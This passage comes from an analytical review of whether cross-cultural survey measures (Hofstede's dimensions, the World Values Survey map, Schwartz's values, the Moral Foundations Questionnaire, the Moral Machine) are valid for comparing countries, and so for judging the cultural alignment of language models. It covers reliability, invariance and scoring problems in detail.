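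To set the constant, C, the researcher needs a second sample from a country that already has a score. The two samples must be matched, which according to *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) means similar in gender, age group, education and occupation. If Japanese nurses get 10 points before the constant is added, C must be 36 to reproduce Japan's score of 46, and Nepal's score becomes 64. But if Dutch nurses get 24, C must be 56 to reproduce the Dutch score, and Nepal's becomes 84. One reference country is not enough, and the instructions ask for at least ten populations. Whatever the value of C, though, Nepal scores 18 points above Japan in the new survey. The same problem has arisen with real data from Nepal. On Hofstede's website, *Dimension data matrix* lists the scores for Nepal and Sri Lanka separately, as plausible results that cannot be combined with the others "with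 confidence".

Even when a country has published scores, they can differ between sources. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) lists two profiles for Saudi Arabia, one under Hofstede's name and one from a study by Almutairi and colleagues. Individualism is 25 in the first and 48 in the second, while indulgence is 52 in the first and 14 in the second. Saudi Arabia's indulgence score is therefore either 16 or 54 points below the American score of 68. *Calibrated to Whom?* avoids the constant by using only differences between profiles, but this does not establish which Saudi profile is right.

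The Culture Factor, a consultancy that sells training based on Hofstede's work, gives conflicting advice on how to read a country's score. Its *Frequently asked questions* offers the rule of thumb that a score above 50 is high and one below 50 is low, but then adds that a score is meaningless without comparison to another country. Only the second statement is consistent with a scoring formula that includes a constant the researcher is free to choose.

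### Tests of the questionnaire

Anchoring a new score to the old ones makes sense only if the new questionnaire measures the same things as IBM's, and researchers have repeatedly failed to show that it does.

In *An international study of the psychometric properties of the Hofstede Values Survey Module 1994*, Spector, Cooper and Sparks (2001) tested this earlier version of the questionnaire with samples from 23 nations or provinces. Within samples, most alphas fell below even the lenient standard of 0.60. Between samples, the level that matters for country scores, only long-term orientation had an acceptable alpha. A factor analysis, which sorts items into groups that vary together, did not recover that version's five dimensions.

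Hofstede replied that the scale must be reliable because the scores were known to be valid, and he suggested that poorly matched samples could explain the result. The logic is sound, since an unreliable measure cannot be valid, but his evidence of validity concerned country scores from the IBM surveys and did not show that a new set of questions was valid. Spector and Cooper then controlled for the demographics of their samples, and the results did not improve.

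Gerlach and Eriksson's study of the current version is much larger, with 22,863 respondents in 57 countries. The survey dates from 2019–2020 and included the items for three of the six dimensions. About four in five respondents were students. To match the samples more closely between countries, Gerlach and Eriksson repeated the consistency analysis with 8,620 female students aged 18 to 28.

| | Individualism | Power distance | Indulgence |
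|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha between countries, full sample | 0.04 | −0.71 | 0.31 |
| Alpha between countries, young female students | 0.13 | −0.34 | 0.37 |
| Correlation with published scores | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

A negative alpha means that the items are negatively correlated on average. By the formula for alpha, −0.71 corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.12 between the four power distance items, so countries that score high on one tend to score slightly low on the others. Matching the samples closely, as Hofstede recommended, raised all three alphas but left them far below 0.70.

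If value scales are formative, as Welzel and colleagues hold, the items of an index need not correlate, but the index must still agree with other measures of the same thing. This one hardly does. Its correlations with the published scores correspond to 3% to 8% of shared variation, and all three confidence intervals include zero. For individualism the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.52, so even its upper end is below the 0.60 that Gerlach and Eriksson consider adequate.

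The items are a more likely cause of the problem than the student sample. The same students also answered questions about autonomy, and their national averages correlated at 0.65 with those from nationally representative samples in 46 countries, so their answers evidently reflected some real differences between countries. This does not prove that students answer questions about jobs as employees would, since many students have never had a boss and most of the items are about work.

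Single items also tended to reproduce the published scores better when they resembled the questions behind those scores. Of the four power distance items, only the one on having two bosses resembles a question from the IBM survey, and only that one came close to reproducing the old scores, with a correlation of 0.54. For indulgence, the best item asked whether people are happy, which is also the closest to the World Values Survey questions behind the published scores. The item on moderation, which should measure restraint, had a correlation of 0.02. Individualism fits this pattern less well, because the question about personal time is almost unchanged from the IBM survey, yet it did not reproduce the published scores either.

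Translation adds a further risk. Hofstede's official *VSM 2013* page offers versions in more than 20 languages, but volunteers supplied them and the site publishes them "without quality control". The questionnaire also has many replacements, and Taras, Steel and Stackhouse (2022) compared seven instruments for Hofstede's model in a sample of 12,462 people.

### Which country differences come back

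Researchers need other data to test the old country differences, because a bad questionnaire does not show that those differences were wrong.

*Improving national cultural indices using a longitudinal meta-analysis of Hofstede's dimensions* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2012) pooled 451 studies with over half a million people from 49 countries and regions. Many of these studies measured Hofstede's dimensions with instruments other than his. The combined scores matched the original country differences fairly closely, but the match weakened over the decades. In 2002 Hofstede had written that recent replications showed no loss of validity, and he expected countries to change in parallel and keep their relative positions. The weakening match suggests that some countries changed more than others, unless the change of instruments caused it.

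The meta-analysis may also be too favourable. Researchers whose scores differed greatly from Hofstede's may have had trouble publishing them, or may have blamed the sample and given up. Taras and colleagues tried to include unpublished studies, but according to Gerlach and Eriksson they did not test how far publication bias affected their data. Still, the meta-analysis's scores for individualism in the 2000s correlated at 0.41 with those from the VSM 2013, compared with 0.23 for Hofstede's own. Power distance showed no such improvement.

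Uncertainty avoidance and masculinity fared worst of the original dimensions in a test that closely followed Hofstede's approach. *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach* (Minkov and Kaasa, 2021) used data from the International Social Survey Program, which had asked over 50,000 people in 47 countries about work goals and stress at work in much the same way as IBM. The items for each dimension did not vary together, and neither set was associated with Hofstede's scores. Minkov and Kaasa call both dimensions "misleading artifacts" of the IBM data.

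Minkov had a rival model to promote, but the samples are hard to fault on Hofstede's terms. They were nationally representative, like those of the World Values Survey, which Hofstede listed in 2013 among the studies with properly matched samples. He had conceded in 2002 that replications usually confirm most of the dimensions but not all, and that different replications confirm different ones. Chance and small numbers of countries could produce that pattern, but Minkov and Kaasa's failure is harder to explain that way. The Culture Factor still publishes the old scores for both dimensions, although it has renamed masculinity "Motivation towards Achievement and Success".

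Minkov's rival model, proposed in *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture* (2017), keeps only two dimensions. It is based on a survey of nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries. Minkov folded power distance into individualism, because countries that score high on one almost always score low on the other, and dropped uncertainty avoidance and masculinity. He recast long-term orientation as "flexibility", the opposite of prizing pride and an unchanging self. He also leaves indulgence out of his later publications, though he has not explicitly disowned it.

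### What is left of individualism

In *A revision of Hofstede's individualism-collectivism dimension* (2017), Minkov, Dutt and colleagues replaced the questions about jobs with seven new items. Each offers an individualist statement, a collectivist one and a midpoint. One contrasts "I see fame and glory as useless to me" with a wish to achieve them, and another is about whether people arrive on time. Wanting fame counts as collectivist, on the theory that status matters most where people depend on privileges for their group. Komisarof and Akaliyski object that people may want fame purely for themselves. Minkov and colleagues admit that the punctuality item and the others for the same part of the construct are "not strongly convincing".

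For 47 more countries, Minkov and Kaasa had to use World Values Survey data and computed individualism from three quite different questions, on whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce are justifiable. The two sets of questions do not give identical rankings, since the most individualist country is the Netherlands by the seven items and Sweden by the other three.

Despite these changes, the new scores correlate at 0.75 with Hofstede's across 58 countries. Two questionnaires with almost no questions in common, given to different kinds of people more than 40 years apart, thus produced broadly similar rankings. The new scores also remove some oddities. Hofstede's scores made India more individualist than Greece and Argentina, and Hungary the most individualist country in Europe after Britain.

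A correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variation unshared, and for some countries the differences are large. The United States' score falls from 91 to 60 and Japan's rises from 46 to 62, so the standard textbook contrast between the two disappears. The Culture Factor adopted the new individualism scores in October 2023, while Hofstede's own website still has the old ones. Researchers who compare a language model with "Hofstede's score" for the United States may therefore be using either 91 or 60.

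The consultancy suggests that rising inequality may have lowered the American score, or that the original score was too high because IBM's American staff were mostly white. Komisarof and Akaliyski list six other indices that place Japan and the United States close together, so the new result is not peculiar to Minkov's items. But many of those indices also rely on self-reports, and the reference-group effect could shrink the gap in all of them. The two disagree about Japan. Komisarof, an American who has spent 27 years there, finds it clearly more collectivist than the United States, while Akaliyski considers it far more individualist than people assume.

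Part of their dispute is about what "individualism" and "collectivism" mean, which more data cannot settle. Minkov and colleagues cite America's weak welfare system as a sign of collectivism, because people without state support have to rely on their families and other groups. Many Americans would call the same system individualist, because it leaves them to rely on themselves.

In *Individualism–Collectivism*, Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues (2025) conclude that Hofstede's scores substantially overstate individualism in English-speaking countries and collectivism in East Asia. In the online supplement, they compare his scores with four other measures in 37 countries. His scores correlate with those four at 0.70 to 0.79, whereas the four correlate with one another at 0.81 to 0.92. Hofstede's ranking is similar to the others, but it is the least accurate of the five if their consensus is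 right.

All of these rankings are closely tied to wealth. Minkov and Kaasa found that their individualism scores correlate at 0.70 or above with national income per head, low corruption, gender equality and innovation. Akaliyski and colleagues used individualism to predict obesity rates in 35 countries, alongside income, schooling, quality of government and five other national conditions. In the supplement, they report a variance inflation factor of 8.4 for Minkov's index, which means that those eight conditions together account for about 88% of the variation in the index. Eight predictors will fit 35 countries rather well even by chance, so the true overlap is probably smaller, but little of the ranking seems to be independent of how rich, educated and well governed a country is.

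Akaliyski and colleagues expect such a link because they think security allows people to value freedom and tolerate differences. On that theory, the overlap is a sign that the index works. But the overlap also means that the individualism score provides little information about what culture adds once a country's income and institutions are known.

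## The World Values Survey map and Schwartz's values

The Inglehart–Welzel map is based on better data than Hofstede's scores. Its samples represent whole populations instead of one company's staff. Researchers also repeat the survey every few years, so they can check whether countries keep their positions.

### How ten questions become a map

Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew the map with a vertical axis from traditional to secular-rational values and a horizontal axis from survival to self-expression values. Each axis depends mainly on five questions. *World Value Survey Data* lists the questions and shows how closely the national averages on each one correlated with its axis across 65 societies surveyed in the 1990s.

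| Axis | Answer that moves a country towards the traditional or survival end | Correlation with the axis |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | God is very important in my life | 0.91 |
| Traditional | Children should learn obedience and religious faith more than independence and determination | 0.88 |
| Traditional | Abortion is never justifiable | 0.78 |
| Traditional | I am very proud of my nationality | 0.78 |
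| Traditional | More respect for authority would be a good thing | 0.72 |
| Survival | Order and stable prices matter more than free speech and a say in government | 0.86 |
| Survival | I am not very happy | 0.81 |
| Survival | Homosexuality is never justifiable | 0.78 |
| Survival | I have not signed a petition and never would | 0.77 |
| Survival | You have to be very careful about trusting people | 0.56 |

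Two of the ten indicators are small indices. For the index on children, respondents choose up to five qualities from a list. Someone who picks faith and obedience but neither independence nor determination scores −2, and someone who does the opposite scores +2.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, rebuilt the map so that they could place AI models on it. They averaged the answers to each question within each of 88 countries and standardized the averages, so that every question had the same spread across countries. They then used principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of the ten averages on which countries differ most (PC1), and then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences (PC2). Some versions also rotate the two axes until each question counts mainly towards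 one of them. Finally, Nguyen and Ahmad rescaled the results to match the published map:

x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

Like Hofstede's constant C, these numbers are only meant to put the scores into a familiar range. But they also stretch the map 12% more horizontally than vertically, so the distance between two countries depends partly on the direction in which they differ. Adding or dropping countries also shifts the scores of the others, because researchers standardize each question across all the countries in the analysis.

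The map loses much of the information in the survey answers. Averaging removes the spread of opinion within each country. *Changing Mass Priorities* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2010) reports that the two axes then keep just over 70% of the variation between countries in the ten indicators. Countries with different answers can also land on the same point. For example, if the questions on the importance of God and national pride have equal weight, a country one standard deviation above average on the first and one below on the second lands in the same place as a country that is average on both. Trust loses the most information, since it shares only about 31% of its variation with its axis.

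The descriptions of the axes are broader than the questions behind them, as with Hofstede's dimensions. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the horizontal axis as showing how free people are from obligations to their kin when they plan their lives, but none of the axis's five questions mentions relatives. One asks about happiness, which is a mood. Another asks about signing petitions, which is an action people may avoid because their government punishes those who sign.

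### Stable positions and what they predict

Countries' relative positions on the map are very stable. Inglehart and Welzel report that positions in successive waves correlate at 0.95 on the survival axis and 0.92 on the traditional axis. But *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* found both "massive cultural change" and lasting differences between traditions in 65 societies. Rich countries have moved towards self-expression together, so their order has stayed much the same.

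Other surveys produce results similar to those of the World Values Survey. Across 22 societies, the share of people who never attend religious services correlated at 0.97 with the share in the European Social Survey, and the two shares differed by only 3.5 percentage points on average. Trust levels correlated at 0.92 with those in other surveys across 28 societies, and average life satisfaction correlated at 0.94 with the Gallup World Poll across 97 countries.

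Careless sampling would be unlikely to produce such agreement. But the map's ten questions don't include attendance at services or life satisfaction, and people can report how often they attend services more easily than how far they think abortion is justifiable. Surveys that use the same wording can also have the same translation errors.

A society's position on the survival axis correlates with its income and level of democracy. Self-expression values correlate at 0.81 with national income per head across 86 societies, and at 0.85 with an index of effective democracy across 90. Among high-income societies, the correlation with income drops to 0.43, but the correlation with democracy is still 0.81, so the axis doesn't simply measure wealth. However, Inglehart and Welzel built that democracy index themselves. Self-expression values correlate less strongly with the research organization Freedom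 House's ratings of political rights and civil liberties, at 0.70 across all societies and 0.54 among rich ones.

They also found that self-expression values in 1990 accounted for just over half of the variation in how far countries democratized by the early 2000s, after controlling for how democratic each country had been in the mid-1980s. This is stronger evidence than a correlation at a single point in time, although something else, such as closeness to Western Europe, could have encouraged both the values and democracy.

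Wealth still accounts for most of the differences between countries on the survival axis. In Inglehart and Welzel (2005), *Exploring the Unknown*, economic conditions alone explained 76% of the variation on that axis, and adding cultural zones such as Protestant Europe or Latin America raised this only to 79%. On the traditional axis, economic conditions explained 33%, cultural zones 56% and the two together 76%. A country's religious and colonial history is much easier to see on this axis. English-speaking countries, for example, are more traditional than their wealth suggests.

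The same article used income, the make-up of the workforce, years of communist rule and cultural zone to predict the map positions of 64 countries in the 1999–2001 survey. On average, a country's predicted and actual positions fitted inside a circle covering less than 2% of the map. That is far better than guessing, but on a square map such a circle can be 16% as wide as the map. Only 12 of the countries were new to the survey. The rest had taken part in earlier waves, which Inglehart and Welzel had used to calculate the adjustment for each zone.

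### Where the value indices fail

A stable and predictive score may still combine questions that do not belong together in every country. Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, tested both axes of the map and Welzel's two newer indices, of secular and emancipative values, on data from 1981 to 2014. They concluded that the scores were not very comparable except among a few advanced post-industrial democracies. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, take this to mean that outside this group the scores lack even the two weaker levels of invariance, configural and metric.

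Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, pointed out that Alemán and Woods's test of emancipative values compared only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, three of them represented by one country each, and left out one of the index's twelve questions. Sokolov therefore ran a fuller test with data from 99 countries.

The emancipative values index is a successor to the self-expression axis. Its questions fall into four groups of three:

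- autonomy, which covers the qualities that children should learn;
- choice, on whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are justifiable;
- equality, on women's claims to education, jobs and political leadership;
- voice, on the priority of free speech and of having a say in government and at work.

In every one of the ten zones, at least one question had a very weak, statistically insignificant or negative loading. A negative loading means that people who give emancipative answers elsewhere tend to give the opposite answer to that question. The index as a whole therefore failed at the configural level, as did three of its four parts. The fourth part, choice, passed, and Sokolov found it comparable across all the countries in the survey using the approximate Bayesian method, which tolerates small differences between countries.

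This gives some support to the Minkov and Kaasa individualism scores that rest on the same three questions. It gives little support to the map, because the question on homosexuality belongs to the horizontal axis, the one on abortion belongs to the vertical axis, and the one on divorce is not among the map's ten questions. The result is also open to some doubt. All three questions use the same scale, from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable", so a national habit of choosing low numbers could shift the answers to all three without making them fail the test.

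In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), Welzel and Inglehart defended their indices by pointing to their links with external outcomes. They also argued that the indices describe societies, so weak coherence among individuals is no objection. Sokolov replied that their own theory depends on individuals, since it holds that prosperity changes what people value and that those people then press for democracy. If so, researchers need to be able to measure those values in individuals.

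Sokolov also corrected for measurement error, which weakened the correlation between national averages on choice and people's willingness to fight for their country from −0.50 to −0.44. The change is modest, but choice is the best-measured part of the index, and the other parts have no comparable model for making the correction. In a simulation, errors shared by everyone in a country made the correlation between two questions twice as strong for national averages as for individuals.

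### Schwartz's circle of values

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, began with a theory of what people need and wrote questions to fit it. In his 1992 theory, values are desirable goals that guide people's lives across many situations. He derived ten values from the needs of individuals, of social interaction and of groups: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and for nature).

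The ten values form a circle in which neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict. Someone who seeks personal success can easily seek status too, but pursuing success often gets in the way of helping others. Two broad contrasts summarize the circle: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. According to the theory, countries may differ in which values people put first, but the circle is the same everywhere.

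The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures these priorities without asking people to name their values. Respondents read short descriptions of a person of their own gender and rate how similar they are to that person on a six-point scale. One portrait for self-direction begins "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her". The European Social Survey uses a version with 21 portraits, three for universalism and two for each of the other values.

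*Bringing Values Back In* (Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, 2008) tested this version on representative samples from 20 countries, with 39,596 respondents in all. The ten values reduced to seven because power merged with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence. The values in each pair are neighbours on the circle, so the merging fits the theory, but it also means that two or three portraits per value are too few to tell neighbours apart.

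The same model, with seven values and a few extra links between portraits and values, fitted tolerably in all 20 countries. Its CFI was 0.91, short of the usual 0.95. CFI did not change when Davidov and colleagues made the loadings equal across countries, so they accepted metric invariance. When they also made the intercepts equal, CFI fell to 0.82, about nine times the drop that researchers usually tolerate. On this evidence, researchers can compare how security values relate to age or to views on immigration across the 20 countries, but they cannot rank all 20 by how much people value security.

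Smaller comparisons may still be possible. For Denmark and Spain, Davidov and colleagues let the intercepts of five portraits differ and then compared the averages. On the six-point scale, Spaniards valued security 0.91 points more than Danes did, and power and achievement 0.42 points more. Danes valued hedonism 0.40 points more. The remaining differences were 0.12 points or less. A gap of 0.91 is probably real, but one of 0.10 could easily depend on which five intercepts the researchers let differ. Which values can be compared also depends on the pair of countries. All seven were comparable between Denmark and Belgium, but only five between Belgium and Spain.

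Longer questionnaires let researchers compare more values across countries. In samples from Poland and Germany, researchers could compare averages for nine of the ten values with the 40-portrait version, but for only seven with the 21-portrait version. Schwartz later divided the circle into 19 narrower values, which are measured with 57 items according to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*. In a test of the refined questionnaire in eight countries, ten of the 19 values reached scalar invariance in nearly every country.

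The structure has also been found outside Europe. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, recovered all 19 values from the answers of 9,590 people in China. Their sample can't show whether Chinese averages are comparable with those of other countries. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of instruments, rates the portrait questionnaires as the best measures of Schwartz's values and reports alphas of 0.77 for openness to change and 0.75 for conservation across 17 countries. Hofstede's current questionnaire has far lower alphas, although they are for national averages rather than individuals.

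### Combining Hofstede with Inglehart

Sjoerd Beugelsdijk and Christian Welzel tried in 2018 to merge Hofstede's framework with Inglehart's. A set of study cards, Buffl's *What are the three revised cultural dimensions combining Hofstede & Inglehart?*, summarizes the result as three dimensions:

- collectivism–individualism, from loyalty to the group to autonomy and liberal values;
- duty–joy, from obligation and restraint to pleasure, creativity and freedom;
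- distrust–trust, from low to high trust in people and institutions.

Individualism remains a dimension after the merger, as it does in Minkov's revision. Joy resembles Hofstede's indulgence. Trust becomes a separate dimension, which makes sense because it fits the survival axis only loosely. Individualism and joy shift strongly between generations, but trust does not. A sample of students would therefore tend to make a country look more individualist than a sample of pensioners would, but not necessarily more trusting.

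Other researchers have found different numbers of dimensions. *Religiosity, neutrality, fairness, skepticism, and societal tranquility* identifies the five dimensions in its title from World Values Survey data. Bañez (2026), in *Shared and Divergent Value Structures in Southeast Asia*, analysed six countries separately and found three fairly robust dimensions, though the weight of each question varied by country. The number of dimensions depends on the questions, the countries and the method, so there is no single right number. Didenko and colleagues add that scores cannot be converted from one framework to another. Merging frameworks therefore requires going back to the survey answers.

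### Rankings, single questions and distances

The surveys support rankings of countries when the gaps are wide, but are less reliable for countries that rank close together. The share of people who say that God is very important in their lives runs from 3% to 98%, and no plausible translation error could produce that range. But even with a correlation of 0.95 between waves, a country's new score typically differs from the one predicted by its old score by about 0.3 of the standard deviation across countries. Near the crowded middle of a ranking of 100 countries, that is about 12 places. Some of the movement is real change, but the gap between 45th and 50th is weak evidence that two countries differ.

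Answers to single questions are the safest data to use, if researchers keep the whole distribution rather than just the average. No information is lost to weighting or projection, anyone can read what respondents were asked, and separate surveys have produced results within a few percentage points of each other. But with only one question, researchers cannot test invariance and, as Sokolov notes, have to assume it. They need to check the translation in other ways, such as by interviewing people about how they understood the wording.

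Small differences in distance on the map are poorly supported. Distances depend on which countries are in the analysis and how the axes are scaled, and the evidence that the underlying scores are comparable is weakest between rich democracies and other countries, where the distances are largest. When Nguyen and Ahmad changed only the tone of their prompts, one AI model moved 2.4 map units, as far as some countries are from each other. Even if the model's position had been stable, being slightly nearer to one country than another would be very weak evidence of whose values it shares.

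## Moral foundations and moral dilemmas

Moral psychologists compare countries mainly by asking people to rate moral statements or by presenting invented dilemmas and recording what people choose or approve of. The ratings suggest large differences between countries, but people react to the dilemmas in much the same way almost everywhere. Part of this contrast probably comes from how people use rating scales.

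### Five concerns and thirty items

Psychologists long studied morality mainly as a matter of harm and justice, but research in India suggested that this was too narrow. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) describes a finding by Richard Shweder and colleagues that Brahmins considered it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Cutting his hair doesn't harm or cheat anyone, so a psychology of harm and justice cannot explain this judgement.

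In 2004 Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed that people everywhere have intuitions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and that each culture builds its own morality on them. Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025), in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, describe the innate part as a draft that learning and experience then revise. To count as a foundation, a concern has to meet five criteria:

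- people commonly raise it when they judge the behaviour of others;
- it triggers quick, automatic feelings;
- it is widespread across cultures, though not necessarily universal;
- there is evidence that people are born prepared for it, such as signs of it in infants or other primates;
- an existing evolutionary theory explains why it would have been useful.

The founders of moral foundations theory usually sort five foundations into two groups, though they have never insisted that there are exactly five. They call care and fairness "individualizing" because these protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity "binding" because these hold groups together.

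Jesse Graham and colleagues published the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) in 2011. It has 30 items, six for each foundation. In one half, people rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is wrong, for example whether some people were treated differently from others. In the other half, they rate how much they agree with a moral judgement, for example that disgusting acts are wrong even if they harm nobody. A shorter version has 20 items.

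Graham and colleagues found that five factors fitted the answers better than one or two, although the fit was below the usual standards. Their respondents were visitors to YourMorals.org who wanted feedback on their own morals. All answered in English, and about 80% were American.

A questionnaire cannot show that a concern is innate, because people in every country might learn the same concern. In 2016, Smith, Alford and colleagues reasoned that innate foundations should be stable over a person's life, and tested for both stability and heritability. On the website for his book The Righteous Mind, Haidt objects that they used a poorer measure the first time than the second, so we can conclude nothing about stability and little about heritability.

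### Opposite verdicts on the five foundations

The first problems appeared within the United States, when Don Davis, Kenneth Rice and colleagues (2016) compared Black and White Americans. The questionnaire reached metric invariance (equal loadings) but not scalar invariance (equal intercepts), so the two groups' average scores were not comparable. Conservatism was also less closely related to authority and purity scores among Black respondents than among White ones. The researchers found the same results in a second sample of 490 people, using four items instead of one to measure conservatism.

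Differences between countries can be greater. Atari and two colleagues found in 2020 that the questionnaire failed every level of invariance between Iran and the United States. Some items were also hard to translate, including one about calling acts wrong for being "unnatural".

Two larger studies of the 20-item version seem to contradict each other. Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier (2020) concluded that the five-factor model did not generalize across 27 countries, while Doğruyol and colleagues (2019) reported that it held in 30 societies.

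Iurino and Saucier recruited about 8,000 people through universities in 27 countries. They divided the countries into three sets of nine so they could revise the five-factor model in one set and test it in the next. They began by fitting the model separately in each country of the first set. In all nine, the estimated correlation between at least one pair of foundations was above 1. Correlations cannot exceed 1, and an estimate that does usually means the model has more factors than the answers support.

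They then pooled those nine countries and let items count towards more than one foundation. Only 10 of the 20 items belonged mainly to the foundation they were written for. The revised model ran properly in six of the nine countries in the second set but in only two of the nine in the third. Across the six countries where it ran, CFI was 0.87, well below the usual minimum of 0.95. It fell to 0.82 when loadings were held equal across countries and to 0.62 when intercepts were also held equal. Both drops far exceed the usual tolerance of 0.01 per step.

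Doğruyol and colleagues compared WEIRD societies with non-WEIRD ones. A five-factor model fitted both groups, but the loadings differed, so the questionnaire reached configural but not metric invariance.

The two papers' results therefore conflict less than their headline conclusions do. Iurino and Saucier required the five factors to appear in individual countries, whereas Doğruyol and colleagues required them only in two broad groups of countries. A group can show five factors even if some countries in it do not. For example, if people in half the countries distinguish care from fairness and people in the other half do not, the combined data will still contain some evidence of two separate factors. The word "stable" in the 2019 title refers only to the number of factors and which items belong to them.

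When loadings differ between groups, researchers cannot safely compare the groups' averages, or even how strongly a foundation such as purity is related to religiosity. The two studies are consistent on this point, and neither supports ranking countries by their MFQ scores.

It is less clear whether the theory or the questionnaire is at fault. Iurino and Saucier point out that they used the short version, had only 139 to 411 people per country and presented the items in a fixed order, which may have inflated the correlations between neighbouring items. They also paid their respondents, who may have been less motivated than people who had sought out a website about their own morals. But two other questionnaires did better in the same survey, so the data can't have been too poor to use. An international team had developed one of those two from the start, while the MFQ was written in the West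 and then used elsewhere.

### The MFQ-2

In 2023, Atari and colleagues published a replacement, the MFQ-2, which divides fairness into two foundations. Equality is the intuition that people should get the same treatment and outcomes, and proportionality is the intuition that rewards should match merit or contribution. Two people may both say that fairness matters greatly to them when one wants equal incomes and the other wants hard workers to earn more.

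The new data support separating equality from proportionality. Across 19 countries, the correlation between the two averaged only 0.21, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. Many people value both, so they are not opposite ends of one scale either.

Atari and colleagues also dropped the items on relevance, which had lowered the old scales' internal consistency. They tested 116 statements in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China and kept 50. They then gave these to 3,902 people in 19 other countries, about 205 in each, and selected the final 36. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well).

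The samples were far more varied than those for the original questionnaire, and Atari and colleagues balanced them by age and gender. But only one of the 19 countries, Japan, was in East or South Asia. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Decoding morality across cultures*, also quotes the researchers' caveat that their respondents "were educated enough to complete the surveys online".

All six scales were internally consistent in every country. Across the 19 countries, the six-factor model had a CFI of 0.896, which is below the usual standard, and an RMSEA of 0.052, which meets the usual standard for that measure. Atari and colleagues call this strong evidence of configural invariance, but given the CFI, the evidence is better described as tolerable.

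They used the alignment method, which looks for country averages that leave most items almost invariant, and did not require exact scalar invariance. They accepted a scale if no more than 25% of its intercepts differed between countries. Each foundation has 114 intercepts, one for each of its six items in each of the 19 countries.

| Foundation | Intercepts that differed | Lowest country average | Highest country average |
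|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 5.3% | Japan, 3.03 | Egypt, 4.38 |
| Equality | 21.9% | Japan, 2.27 | Egypt, 3.56 |
| Proportionality | 11.4% | Japan, 3.14 | Egypt, 4.37 |
| Loyalty | 24.6% | Japan, 2.66 | Egypt, 4.42 |
| Authority | 16.7% | Japan, 2.67 | Nigeria, 4.21 |
| Purity | 39.5% | Ireland, 2.51 | Egypt, 4.19 |

Almost no loadings differed, a clear improvement on the old questionnaire. Five foundations also met the 25% limit for differing intercepts, though loyalty only just passed, with 28 of 114 (24.6%) differing. Purity exceeded the limit. Atari and colleagues consider the averages for the five passing foundations comparable but advise caution in comparing those for purity.

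Some of the foundations are also narrower than their names suggest. The two items most closely tied to the purity factor are about chastity (a loading of 0.84) and admiring people who stay virgins until marriage (0.79). The items on treating the body as a temple, preferring natural medicines and avoiding foul language all have loadings below 0.30. A country's purity score therefore largely measures attitudes to sex. Loyalty similarly depends mostly on three items about loyalty to one's country, while an item about sports teams hardly counts.

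The division into individualizing and binding foundations did not appear in most countries. Atari and colleagues checked which foundations clustered together and found a single cluster in 16 of the 19 countries. Ireland and New Zealand had two, with care and equality in one and the rest in the other, much as in the United States. Peru also had two, but equality clustered with purity. Researchers who reduce the foundations to these two types are using a pattern known mainly from English-speaking countries.

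### Tests of the MFQ-2 since 2025

Wild and colleagues tested the MFQ-2 on 1,049 trainee teachers at a university in Ghana, who filled it in on paper in English. The six-factor model fitted well, with a CFI of 0.980, but a one-factor model also exceeded the usual threshold of 0.95, with a CFI of 0.956. Although six factors fitted better than one, the high CFI is therefore weak evidence that these students distinguish six moral concerns.

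Some of the scales were unreliable, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.58 for purity, 0.66 for proportionality and 0.67 for equality, below the usual minimum of 0.70. When Wild and colleagues modelled individualizing and binding morality as two broader factors, the factors correlated at 0.97, so they were practically the same. The questionnaire worked similarly for men and women, but the study had no data from a second country, so it can't show whether Ghanaian scores are comparable with those from other countries.

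Cantarero, Wnęk and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality as a predictor of utilitarian sacrifices*, found an acceptable fit for the six factors of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2 in Poland, with 765 participants across three studies. Magallares, Frisari and Catena-Fernández (2026), in *The Spanish moral foundations questionnaire-2*, report adequate reliability in four Spanish studies. These results suggest that researchers can use the questionnaire within Poland or within Spain, but they do not establish that an average score of 3.5 means the same thing in both countries.

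### The Moral Machine

A habit of choosing the middle or the top of a rating scale cannot affect the answer to a dilemma with two options. The largest collection of such choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill and whom it should spare. In 2018, Edmond Awad, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues reported the results of almost 40 million decisions, made in ten languages by people in 233 countries and territories.

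The scenarios randomly varied nine factors, including the number of people at risk, their age, sex and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. This let Awad and colleagues estimate how much each factor changed the chance that visitors would spare someone. The three strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

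For comparisons between countries, they used the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped them by how similar their preferences were. This gave three clusters:

- a Western one, with North America and much of Europe;
- an Eastern one, with countries such as Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia;
- a Southern one, mostly in Latin America but also including France and some countries with French influence.

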